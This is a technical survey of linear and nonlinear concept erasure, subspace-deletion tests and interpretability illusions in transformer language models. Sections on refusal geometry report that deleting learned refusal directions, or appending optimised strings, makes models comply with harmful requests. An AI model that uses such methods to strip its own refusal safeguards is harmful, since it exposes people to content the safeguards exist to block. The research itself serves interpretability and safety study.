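A transformer's nonlinear operations can combine orthogonal parts of its activations. Suppose two bits x and y are stored in orthogonal directions, and a neuron computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged but makes the neuron output 0 for either value of y. One such neuron is also enough to compute the exclusive-or, since x + y − 2·max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 exactly when the bits differ.

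Normalisation mixes subspaces even before a neuron receives its input. A Llama model divides the residual stream by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), ignoring a constant factor. If we delete the first entry, we get (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). The second entry was 4 in both cases, but its normalised value rose from 0.8 to 1. Deleting 1% of an activation's squared length increases the remaining coordinates by only 0.5% after normalisation, whereas deleting half increases them by 41%.

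Whether real models mix particular orthogonal directions is a question for interventions, because the angle at one layer can't answer it.

### Concept erasure by repeated projection

The duplicated bit is a practical problem for concept erasure, which tries to remove information about a chosen property from a model's vectors. An eraser has to delete every linear copy of the information. Shrinking the copies isn't enough, because a newly fitted linear probe can undo the shrinking with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports an experiment with a filter that shrinks the target's coordinates without setting them to zero. Across three language models and seven target properties, newly fitted linear probes averaged 0.893 accuracy both before and after filtering.

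Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project the classifier's weight vectors out of all the data.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

Orthogonal directions can carry the same information. If a bit is duplicated along e₁ and e₂, a classifier can still find it along e₂ after e₁ is projected out. Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear classifier to distinguish male-biased from female-biased words in GloVe word vectors, projecting out the direction it used after each round. Accuracy was 100% at the start and 49.3% after 35 rounds.

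Correlated features can make INLP delete more than necessary. Belrose and colleagues (2023) give an example in *LEACE*, the paper that introduced the method of the same name. Let the label Z be +1 or −1. The activation's first entry, X₁, is +1 or −1 independently of Z, and its second entry is X₁ + Z. The best linear probe subtracts the first entry from the second to get the label, so its weights are (−1, 1), but the class means differ along (0, 1). The table gives the four possible activations and the result of three edits, including LEACE.

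| Activation | Label | Probe direction projected out | Difference in means projected out | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Projecting out the probe direction disables that probe, but the average activation is still (0.5, 0.5) for one label and (−0.5, −0.5) for the other, and a new probe can use this difference. A second round of INLP would have to remove the line on which all the points now lie. This would erase all the remaining information, including X₁, which is unrelated to the label.

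Projecting out the difference in means avoids this because it makes the two averages equal in a single step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this projection with INLP for removing gender from word vectors. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

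### Why LEACE uses the covariance

Belrose and colleagues proved that a concept is linearly erased if and only if all its classes have the same mean activation. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class mean. If the loss is convex, as squared error and cross-entropy are, Jensen's inequality implies that the predictor's average loss on the class is at least the loss from always predicting that average output. A linear predictor therefore can't beat the best constant guess when all the class means are equal. If the means differ, some linear predictor does better. The means are equal exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

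Many edits make the means equal, so Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest one. With two classes, let μ be the overall mean, δ the difference between the class means, and Σ the covariance of the activations. If Σ is invertible, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) computes

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE uses the weights Σ⁻¹δ to compute how much to remove, then subtracts that amount along δ. In the example, the weights point along (−1, 1), so LEACE subtracts X₂ − X₁ = Z from the second entry and leaves (X₁, X₁). This removes the label but keeps the part of the second entry that is predictable from the first. An ordinary projection along δ sets the whole second entry to zero, so it changes the activations twice as much.

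LEACE is equivalent to whitening the activations, projecting out the difference in means, and undoing the whitening. The result is usually an oblique projection in the original space. The same edit minimises the mean squared change under every inner product, whereas most other calculations with subspaces depend on which inner product is used.

LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to try to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, with 18 tags such as noun and verb. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one.

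They also erased parts of speech at every layer of larger language models. Editing one layer changes later layers' activations, so they fitted the erasers in layer order, applying each one before fitting the next. In LLaMA-7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, an older method that uses an orthogonal projection, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequencies alone (2.90). Erasing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Both LEACE and SAL remove the linear information about parts of speech, so much of the extra damage from SAL must come from deleting other information. Someone who tried only SAL would overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

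### What remains after linear erasure

Neither method removes information that only a nonlinear function can read. The exclusive-or is an extreme case. Its two classes, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing, although the activation completely determines the label. A linear rule with a well-chosen threshold can still get three of the four points right, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem concerns convex losses, not classification accuracy.

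The gap is large in practice. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered the words' gender bias with 85.0% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four vision models' vectors for photographs of faces. It measured how often a classifier scored a random image with an attribute above a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. On the images used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires, so testing on those images would have revealed no problem.

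Nonlinear erasers are meant to close the gap. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the usual choice as between linear methods with an incomplete guarantee and nonlinear methods that work better but offer weaker guarantees. It proposes an autoencoder with guarantees under stated conditions. Nonlinear erasure can also damage the model's other knowledge. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), recovering the property became steadily harder as the eraser kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear reader from recovering a property while leaving the rest of the activation intact.

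Correlation between two labels creates a further difficulty, even for linear readers. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which they wanted to preserve evidence of a collapsed lung and hide the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. LEACE makes the overall covariance with the tube label zero, which implies

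average covariance within the two diagnosis groups = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of images with a collapsed lung, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares with a tube among patients with and without the diagnosis, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors of those groups after erasure. If the labels are associated and the diagnosis still shifts the mean, the right-hand side isn't zero, so some linear information about the tube must remain within at least one diagnosis group. The formula doesn't include the angle between the diagnosis and tube directions, so orthogonality can't prevent this.

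In the experiment, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best classifiers could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771. Another version of LEACE removes differences between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis group. It raised the linear score for the diagnosis to 0.865, but the score for detecting the tube within the groups was still 0.767.

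## Testing separation by changing the model's activations

Later layers can combine orthogonal parts of an activation, so an engineer can't predict from the angle between the virology and cookery subspaces how deleting one will affect answers about the other. To find out, the engineer has to delete each subspace separately and test the model on both subjects.

### The two-way test

Let A be the subspace for virology and B the subspace for cookery.

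1. Collect questions on both subjects that played no part in estimating A or B.
2. Project A out of the activations at the chosen layer, run the rest of the model, and record its accuracy on both sets of questions.
3. Restore A, project out B, and record both accuracies again.
4. Repeat with random subspaces that have the same dimension and remove the same amount of variance.

Recording the log-probability of each correct answer also helps, because a deletion can lower it without changing the model's answer.

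The fourth step is too easy to pass if the random planes match A only in dimension. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions holds on average 2/4096, or about 0.05%, of the activations' variance. If the plane for virology holds 10%, deleting it removes about 200 times as much variance and may do more damage for that reason alone. One remedy is to build planes from random combinations of the leading principal components of activations on ordinary text, and keep those that hold about as much variance as A.

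The table gives two sets of results for four-option questions, on which guessing would get 25%. All the numbers are invented.

| Deleted subspace | Passes: virology | Passes: cookery | Fails: virology | Fails: cookery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 78% | 80% | 78% |
| Virology | 31% | 76% | 31% | 49% |
| Cookery | 79% | 34% | 78% | 34% |
| Random, matched | 77% | 75% | 77% | 75% |

In the passing case, deleting either subject ruins the model's score on that subject and lowers its score on the other no more than a random deletion does. In the failing case, deleting virology also lowers the cookery score by 29 points. Deleting only cookery would not have revealed this. The random deletion shows that cookery answers are not simply fragile. Perhaps questions about food safety depend on the model's knowledge of microbes.

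If deleting A left virology at 80%, the test would be inconclusive, because the model might not use A or might also store the same information elsewhere.

Instead of deleting the contents of A, the engineer can replace them with those from a question about another virus. The model should then give the answer for that virus, while a swap in A during a cookery question should change nothing. A swap usually disturbs the activation less than a deletion and tests a more specific prediction, but the engineer has to know what the new answer should be.

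### Orthogonal refusal directions that affect each other

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether orthogonal directions stay independent through the rest of a network. They started with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction v, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then used gradient descent to find a second direction r, orthogonal to v. They optimized r so that projecting it out would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

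They ran 128 harmful instructions through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and measured the cosine between the last token's activation h and each direction at every layer. Projecting out either r or v weakened the other in the later layers. Orthogonality guarantees only that projecting out v leaves r·h unchanged at the moment of the edit. The next layer computes its update from the edited activation, and this update can have a different component along r.

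Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each layer ℓ in the set,

cos(h_ℓ, r) = cos(h_ℓ without v, r) and cos(h_ℓ, v) = cos(h_ℓ without r, v)

Here "h_ℓ without v" is the activation when the researchers project out v after every layer's update, so the condition covers effects that build up through the network. Exact equality is nearly impossible because deleting v also shortens the activation. If v accounts for 10% of the squared length, deleting it raises the cosine with r by about 5%, even when r·h doesn't change. In practice, the researchers added the average squared change in the cosines to the training loss and looked for directions that kept this change small.

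They found such a direction in Gemma 2 2B, and it and v barely affected each other. They then searched for more, requiring each to be independent of v and of all the earlier ones. Deleting any of the first few made the model comply with harmful requests more often than deleting a random direction did, though later ones worked less well. Deleting several together worked better than deleting one, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting v alone. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions make different contributions to refusal.

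Representational independence isn't evidence of separable knowledge here, because all these directions control the same behaviour. The condition also covers only two directions at one token. Deleting v could leave r unchanged but still change a third direction that the other task needs. Representational independence is a stronger requirement than orthogonality in the ways that matter here, but it can't replace measuring the model's answers.

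### Whether overlap predicts side effects

If angles were a good guide to separability, deleting a subspace would do more damage to behaviours whose subspaces overlap with it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on their five categories of refused request in six Gemma, Llama and Mistral chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They projected one category's plane out of the activations and measured the change in the log-probability of REFUSE minus that of COMPLY on new requests from every category.

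The table gives averages over the last twelve layers for the three smaller models. The overlap scores are for planes estimated after removing the two directions most correlated with the decision to refuse. The last column gives the correlation between a pair's overlap score and how much deleting one category affects the other.

| Model | Overlap score | Effect on own category | Effect on other categories | Correlation |
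|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.21 |

Deleting a category's plane affected other categories over 90% as much as its own, even in Gemma-2-9B, where the average overlap was fairly low. Overlap only weakly predicted which pairs would interfere most, and the correlation depended on the analysis. When Sharma and colleagues removed four decision directions instead of two, the correlation fell to 0.02 in Llama-3-8B, 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.04 in Mistral-7B. Among the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B didn't follow the pattern.

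The overlap score is symmetric, so it also can't explain why side effects depend on which of two planes is deleted. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the plane for deception strongly affected refusals of sexual content, but deleting the plane for sexual content had little effect on refusals of deception. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a deletion has stronger side effects when its plane lies at a small angle to the decision directions. Their results for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B support this, but in an appendix on the larger models, they report stronger effects at larger angles for several of them.

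The comparison is mismatched because the overlap scores were measured on planes without the decision directions, while the deletions used the original planes. A deletion may therefore remove decision directions that the overlap score leaves out.

All five categories also end in the same choice, REFUSE or COMPLY, so a plane that influences this choice can change it for every category, whatever its angle to the other planes. Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The experiments show that changing one kind of refusal alone is hard, but they don't test whether a model's knowledge of copyright is separable from its knowledge of phishing.

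Deleting the fitted planes had 147 to 319 times the effect of deleting random planes, so the fitted planes clearly matter to the decision. But the random planes matched the fitted ones only in dimension and layer, and some of this ratio may be due to deleting the random planes removing so little variance.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Even a swap that produces exactly the predicted answer can point to the wrong subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation and output are

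h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first entry varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second can change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Only the third carries x to the output.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't involve the third entry. For an input of 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along this direction with the one from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected entry has made the dormant entry nonzero.

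Deletion can mislead in the same way. For an input of 5, projecting out this direction turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0. The third entry is still 5, but an engineer might conclude from the output that the deleted direction held x. A subspace of this kind for virology could pass the two-way test even though moving it to another system wouldn't transfer the knowledge.

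Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this prediction. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace by optimising the effect of swapping activations within it, to find one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream after it. The swapped-in activations came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared.

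| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its causally relevant part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP turns 3,072 hidden entries into an update with 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions can't affect its output. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers yielded an even more effective direction, so such a direction needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Its causally relevant part was the part read by the three attention heads that mostly copy the name.

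The same problem occurs with factual knowledge. In GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, swaps along learned MLP directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected component or swapped the whole activation. They connect this result with ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's output weights. Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A dormant pathway would explain this, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored.

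### The reply, and a comparison with the whole activation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next part of the model ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected component. In the copying network, removing the disconnected component from the third entry's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

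The 20% comes from using a vector of length 0.45. A projection onto a line uses a vector of length 1, and the swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), with the full output of 5. The effective part of the misleading direction lies on the same line, so that direction also passes the test. With either vector length, the test can't distinguish the misleading direction from the faithful one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Their argument therefore depends on GPT-2, where the MLP is a distinct component and swapping its whole activation has almost no effect.

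Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because swaps along the MLP directions changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they would call a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a component that moves the model's preference almost halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

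Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two prompts' activations and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, a swap along a unit vector u has the effect

e(u) = (w·u)(u·Δ)

Over a complete set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole activation. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), swapping the whole activation has no effect. But a swap along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1/2, and one along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1/2. Two orthogonal directions can therefore each look important even though their effects cancel when the model runs normally.

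Training can favour such directions because distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the direction's effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied the method to the final activation in fourteen models, and on almost all tasks the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation. For the sentiment of film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, since its effect is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

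### Checks on a learned subspace

These results suggest several checks before accepting a subspace that someone found by optimising its effect:

- Work in the residual stream where possible, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Every update to a token passes through it, so an earlier component can't bypass the edit.
- Swap the whole activation at the same place. If the subspace has a much larger effect, the excess may come from the training objective.
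- If some dimensions can't affect the next component, delete them from the subspace and repeat the swap, using vectors of length 1.
- Test on new names, topics and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search could overfit when the training data contained few names.
- See whether ordinary text can change the contents of the subspace. Wollschläger and colleagues found strings that, when added to harmful requests, suppressed one of their independent directions and made the model comply 36% of the time. This was similar to the success rate from deleting the direction, although they had also optimised the strings to produce compliance.

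### Damage, recovery and edit size

A deletion can look selective simply because the test questions cover only two subjects. Measuring prediction loss on ordinary text and scores on unrelated benchmarks can reveal wider damage. Wollschläger and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Deleting the difference-in-means refusal direction lowered the scores of all seven models by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Deleting their own directions, which they had trained to leave responses to harmless requests unchanged, lowered the scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points. Some of the damage therefore came from the choice of direction rather than from losing the ability to refuse.

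Later layers can also compensate for a deletion. Makelov and colleagues cite experiments by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over after an earlier one was disabled. A subspace can then seem irrelevant even though the model normally uses it. To detect this, one can train a new probe on later layers after the deletion, or project the subspace out again after every layer. If accuracy on virology falls only with repeated deletion, later layers were probably restoring the information. The random subspaces also need to be deleted after every layer, because repeated deletion is a larger edit than deleting once.

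The result may also depend on the size of the edit. A partial deletion replaces h with h − αP_A h, where P_A h is the part of h in A. Setting α to 0.5 removes half of that part, and setting it to 1 removes all of it. In steering, the length of the added vector sets the size of the edit. Two edits are therefore easier to compare at strengths that reduce accuracy on virology by the same amount.

It is best to report results at several strengths. If damage to cookery rises steadily with α, cookery probably depends on something in A. If the damage appears suddenly at high α, the edit may have pushed the activations outside the range that later layers can handle. Either way, if the model keeps its cookery at α = 0.5 but loses it at α = 1, an engineer can use the edit to weaken the virology but not to remove it without also losing the cookery.

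## Which kinds of knowledge lie in separate subspaces

Evidence from interventions suggests that models keep recalled facts separate from information in the prompt, and familiar tasks separate from new ones. The evidence for languages is mostly geometric, and there is very little for subject domains such as virology and cookery. Angles alone are rarely enough to show that two kinds of knowledge are separate, so the strongest results are those that pass some version of the two-way test, in which changing each subspace affects the corresponding ability but not the other.

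### Finding subspaces without labels

Neighbour distance minimization (NDM) divides the whole activation space into subspaces using only a collection of activations, without labels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) bases the method on an argument about which features can share dimensions. The previous token can't be both "the" and "of", so a model can store the two possibilities in overlapping directions without confusing them. Features that often occur together would interfere if their directions overlapped, so it helps to make them orthogonal. Mutually exclusive features should therefore gather in one subspace, and different groups of features should be orthogonal to each other.

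Huang and Hahn first checked this in a small network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature from each group was active at a time. The trained network represented each group in a five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were orthogonal.

NDM looks for such groups as follows:

1. Start with an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect the activation space without changing any lengths or angles. Cut the rotated coordinates into equal blocks (32 coordinates each for GPT-2).
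2. In each block, measure the distance from every activation to its nearest neighbour in a large sample of other activations.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce these distances.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by their total number of dimensions. Merge the two blocks if the result exceeds a threshold.
5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

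If ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the rotated activation Rh_n, and n* is its nearest neighbour within that block, step 3 minimises

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥ_{n*}⁽ˢ⁾‖

Suppose a block holds one variable with ten possible values. Its activations then form about ten clusters, and most have a close neighbour. If the block mixes two such variables, there are up to a hundred combinations, and neighbours in a sample of the same size are typically further apart. Reducing the distances between neighbours therefore tends to put each variable in its own block.

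Because R is orthogonal, the resulting subspaces are at right angles to each other whatever the model has learned. Huang and Hahn therefore had to test separately whether each subspace holds a distinct kind of information.

### Tests on known computations in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn used two computations that earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2 small. In one, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. NDM divided the 768 dimensions after layer 9 into 13 subspaces. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a sentence in which the year ended in 01, and measured how much the total probability of valid endings fell. Replacing the contents of one 64-dimensional subspace lowered it by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest fall was 5.4 points, from a 128-dimensional subspace.

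They summarised this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. For effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S in S subspaces, it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |Δ_i − Δ_j| / (2S Σ_i Δ_i)

The score is 0 if all the subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. It was also calculated after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance, because a very large subspace could score well just by containing everything.

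NDM averaged 0.71 over five tests and all three versions of the coefficient. Clusters of sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.56, the better of two divisions by principal components 0.38, and a random rotation 0.21. The 0.71 somewhat overstates NDM's performance because it came from the best of 24 settings that Huang and Hahn compared on these same tests, but 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56. In the test of isolating a person's name, the feature clusters concentrated the unadjusted effect better than NDM, with a coefficient of 0.74 against 0.50.

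To interpret the subspaces, Huang and Hahn looked for texts whose activations pointed in similar directions within one of them. At layer 4, they found subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. They found no clear meaning for two of the eleven subspaces, and several others held slightly different versions of the last few words.

### Recalled facts and facts in the prompt

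Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the models prompts stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and asked for his field. A model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Without intervention, Qwen copied about 60% of the time.

The researchers changed the prompts in two ways. In one version, they replaced both mentions of the laureate with an invented name, so the model had nothing to recall. In the other, they replaced only the first mention, so the name in the question no longer matched the one in the false statement and the model had nothing to copy. They then moved the contents of one subspace at a time, at every token, from a changed prompt into the original.

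In Qwen, after the attention heads of layer 11, one subspace with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions affected only recall. Replacing its contents with those from the prompt with nothing to recall made the model always give the copied answer. Replacing them with those from the prompt with nothing to copy left the share of recalled answers at its normal level. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. Some subspaces in Gemma were similarly selective. When the space was divided using principal components or random rotations, subspaces that affected one kind of answer tended to affect the other too.

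Interventions showed this separation in tests on 552 laureates in Qwen and 719 in Gemma. But the subspaces may separate the routes by which the model reaches an answer, rather than the facts themselves. For example, Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace could affect copying because it records that a name has appeared before.

A second subspace in Qwen also affected recalled answers. Judging by the texts with similar activations, the 256-dimensional subspace holds facts about the name at the current token, while the second can hold facts about an earlier name. Huang and Hahn suggest that an MLP retrieves the fact at the name and attention heads then carry it to later tokens, but they haven't tested this. Although the two subspaces are exactly orthogonal, deleting only one could leave a copy of the same fact in the other.

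Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, looked for just one direction for stored knowledge, u_p, and one for the prompt, u_c. They worked with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Minder and colleagues had earlier used a single direction for conflicts between the two sources. One coordinate can show which source is winning, but it can't distinguish a case where both strongly support the answer from one where neither does. With two directions, the share of stored knowledge in an activation h is

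|u_p·h| / (|u_p·h| + |u_c·h|)

This share was high while the models generated explanations with hallucinated content, and intervening on the stored-knowledge direction reduced the hallucinations. That intervention is the evidence for two usable controls. The orthogonality of the directions adds no further evidence because the training procedure enforced it, as with NDM.

### The correct answer and the chosen answer

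A model's activations can contain the correct answer to a question the model gets wrong. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same activations, a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 56.7% correctly, while the knowledge probe predicted the correct option for 76.3%.

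Each probe's weights span a subspace of three or four dimensions, depending on the number of options. On the three benchmarks with the largest disagreements between knowledge and prediction, the mean principal angle between the two subspaces was 60–80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in the later ones. Random subspaces of the same size had a mean angle of about 88.7°.

The researchers also compared the contents of the subspaces using linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA). Take the activations for n questions. Put their coordinates in one subspace into the rows of a matrix X and their coordinates in the other into the rows of Y, using an orthonormal basis for each subspace, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

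CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 0 if no coordinate in one subspace correlates with any coordinate in the other. It is 1 if the two sets of coordinates are identical up to a rotation and a change of scale.

If activations were uncorrelated and varied equally in every direction, CKA would equal the overlap score for two subspaces of equal dimension. Real activations are correlated, so the two measures can differ completely. For example, when a model writes the same bit along two orthogonal axes, the principal angle between the axes is 90°, but the CKA between the activations along them is 1.

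For the knowledge and prediction subspaces, CKA stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 across the layers, against at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The contents of the two subspaces were clearly related, even where the angles between them were close to chance. This makes sense because the two probes have the same label for every question that the model answers correctly.

Across eight benchmarks, the mean angle was larger where the model's choice more often disagreed with the knowledge probe. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen2.5 7B, though with so few benchmarks the Qwen result could be chance (p = 0.106). Part of this relationship is built into the method, because if a model answered every question correctly, the two probes would have identical training labels and should learn the same subspace.

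Park and colleagues also changed the activations. Let W_p contain the weights of the prediction probe, and let z_k and z_p be the scores that the knowledge and prediction probes give to the options. Their edit is

h_new = h + W_p(W_pᵀW_p)⁻¹(z_k − z_p)

The edit is the smallest change to the activation that makes the prediction probe's scores equal the knowledge probe's scores for the original activation. Applying it at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. So the prediction subspace affects the model's choice, but the edit doesn't test whether either signal remains when the other is deleted.

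It is also unclear how much of the probe's advantage reflects the model's own knowledge, since the probe learns from the benchmark's correct answers. On questions about stereotypes, "undetermined" is correct about half the time. Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. Some of that difference could come from the probes learning how often this option is correct.

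### Familiar tasks and new tasks

The clearest result from deleting each of two subspaces separately comes from small transformers. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained a six-layer model on sequences of rolls, each from a single biased die. A model can predict the next roll by recognising a die from its training, or by estimating the die's probabilities from the rolls so far. The second method also works for new dice.

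When the researchers trained on only three dice, the activations at middle layers approximately followed

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

Here μ is the mean activation at that position, ν depends on the latest roll, and θ_k is the difference between the mean for die k and the overall mean. The weights β_k are nonnegative, add up to 1, and closely followed the Bayesian probability of each die given the rolls so far. When Yan and colleagues set the weights to other values, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice.

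The three vectors θ_k sum to zero, so they span only a plane. A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary freely, so a plane can't represent every new die. Yan and colleagues prove that when tasks vary in many more dimensions than the plane has, a model that predicts new tasks accurately must sometimes represent them outside the plane. The theorem doesn't imply that these representations are orthogonal to the plane.

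To see when a separate subspace forms, they trained models on sequences from dice, with 90% coming from three common dice and the rest from a varying number of rare ones. Early in training, the mean activations for new dice lay largely in the plane of the common dice. These activations stayed partly in that plane when there were few rare dice, but when there were many, their overlap with it gradually fell to the chance level as the model switched from recognising dice to estimating probabilities. The switch came earlier in training when there were more rare dice.

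Adding rare dice also left fewer sequences for each one. When the researchers kept the amount of data per rare die constant, the switch did not occur in the range they could test. Widening the activations from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the switch. The separation therefore seems to depend on how much data the model has for each task, not on a shortage of dimensions.

For the deletions, they searched the space orthogonal to the plane for a small subspace that mattered for the rare tasks. They repeated the experiment with random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it (Markov chains) and with linear regression problems. In the table, 100% means an edit erased everything the model had gained from reading the sequence. Values above 100% mean the model predicted worse than it would have without that gain.

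| Experiment | Delete plane: common tasks | Delete plane: new tasks | Edit other subspace: common tasks | Edit other subspace: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
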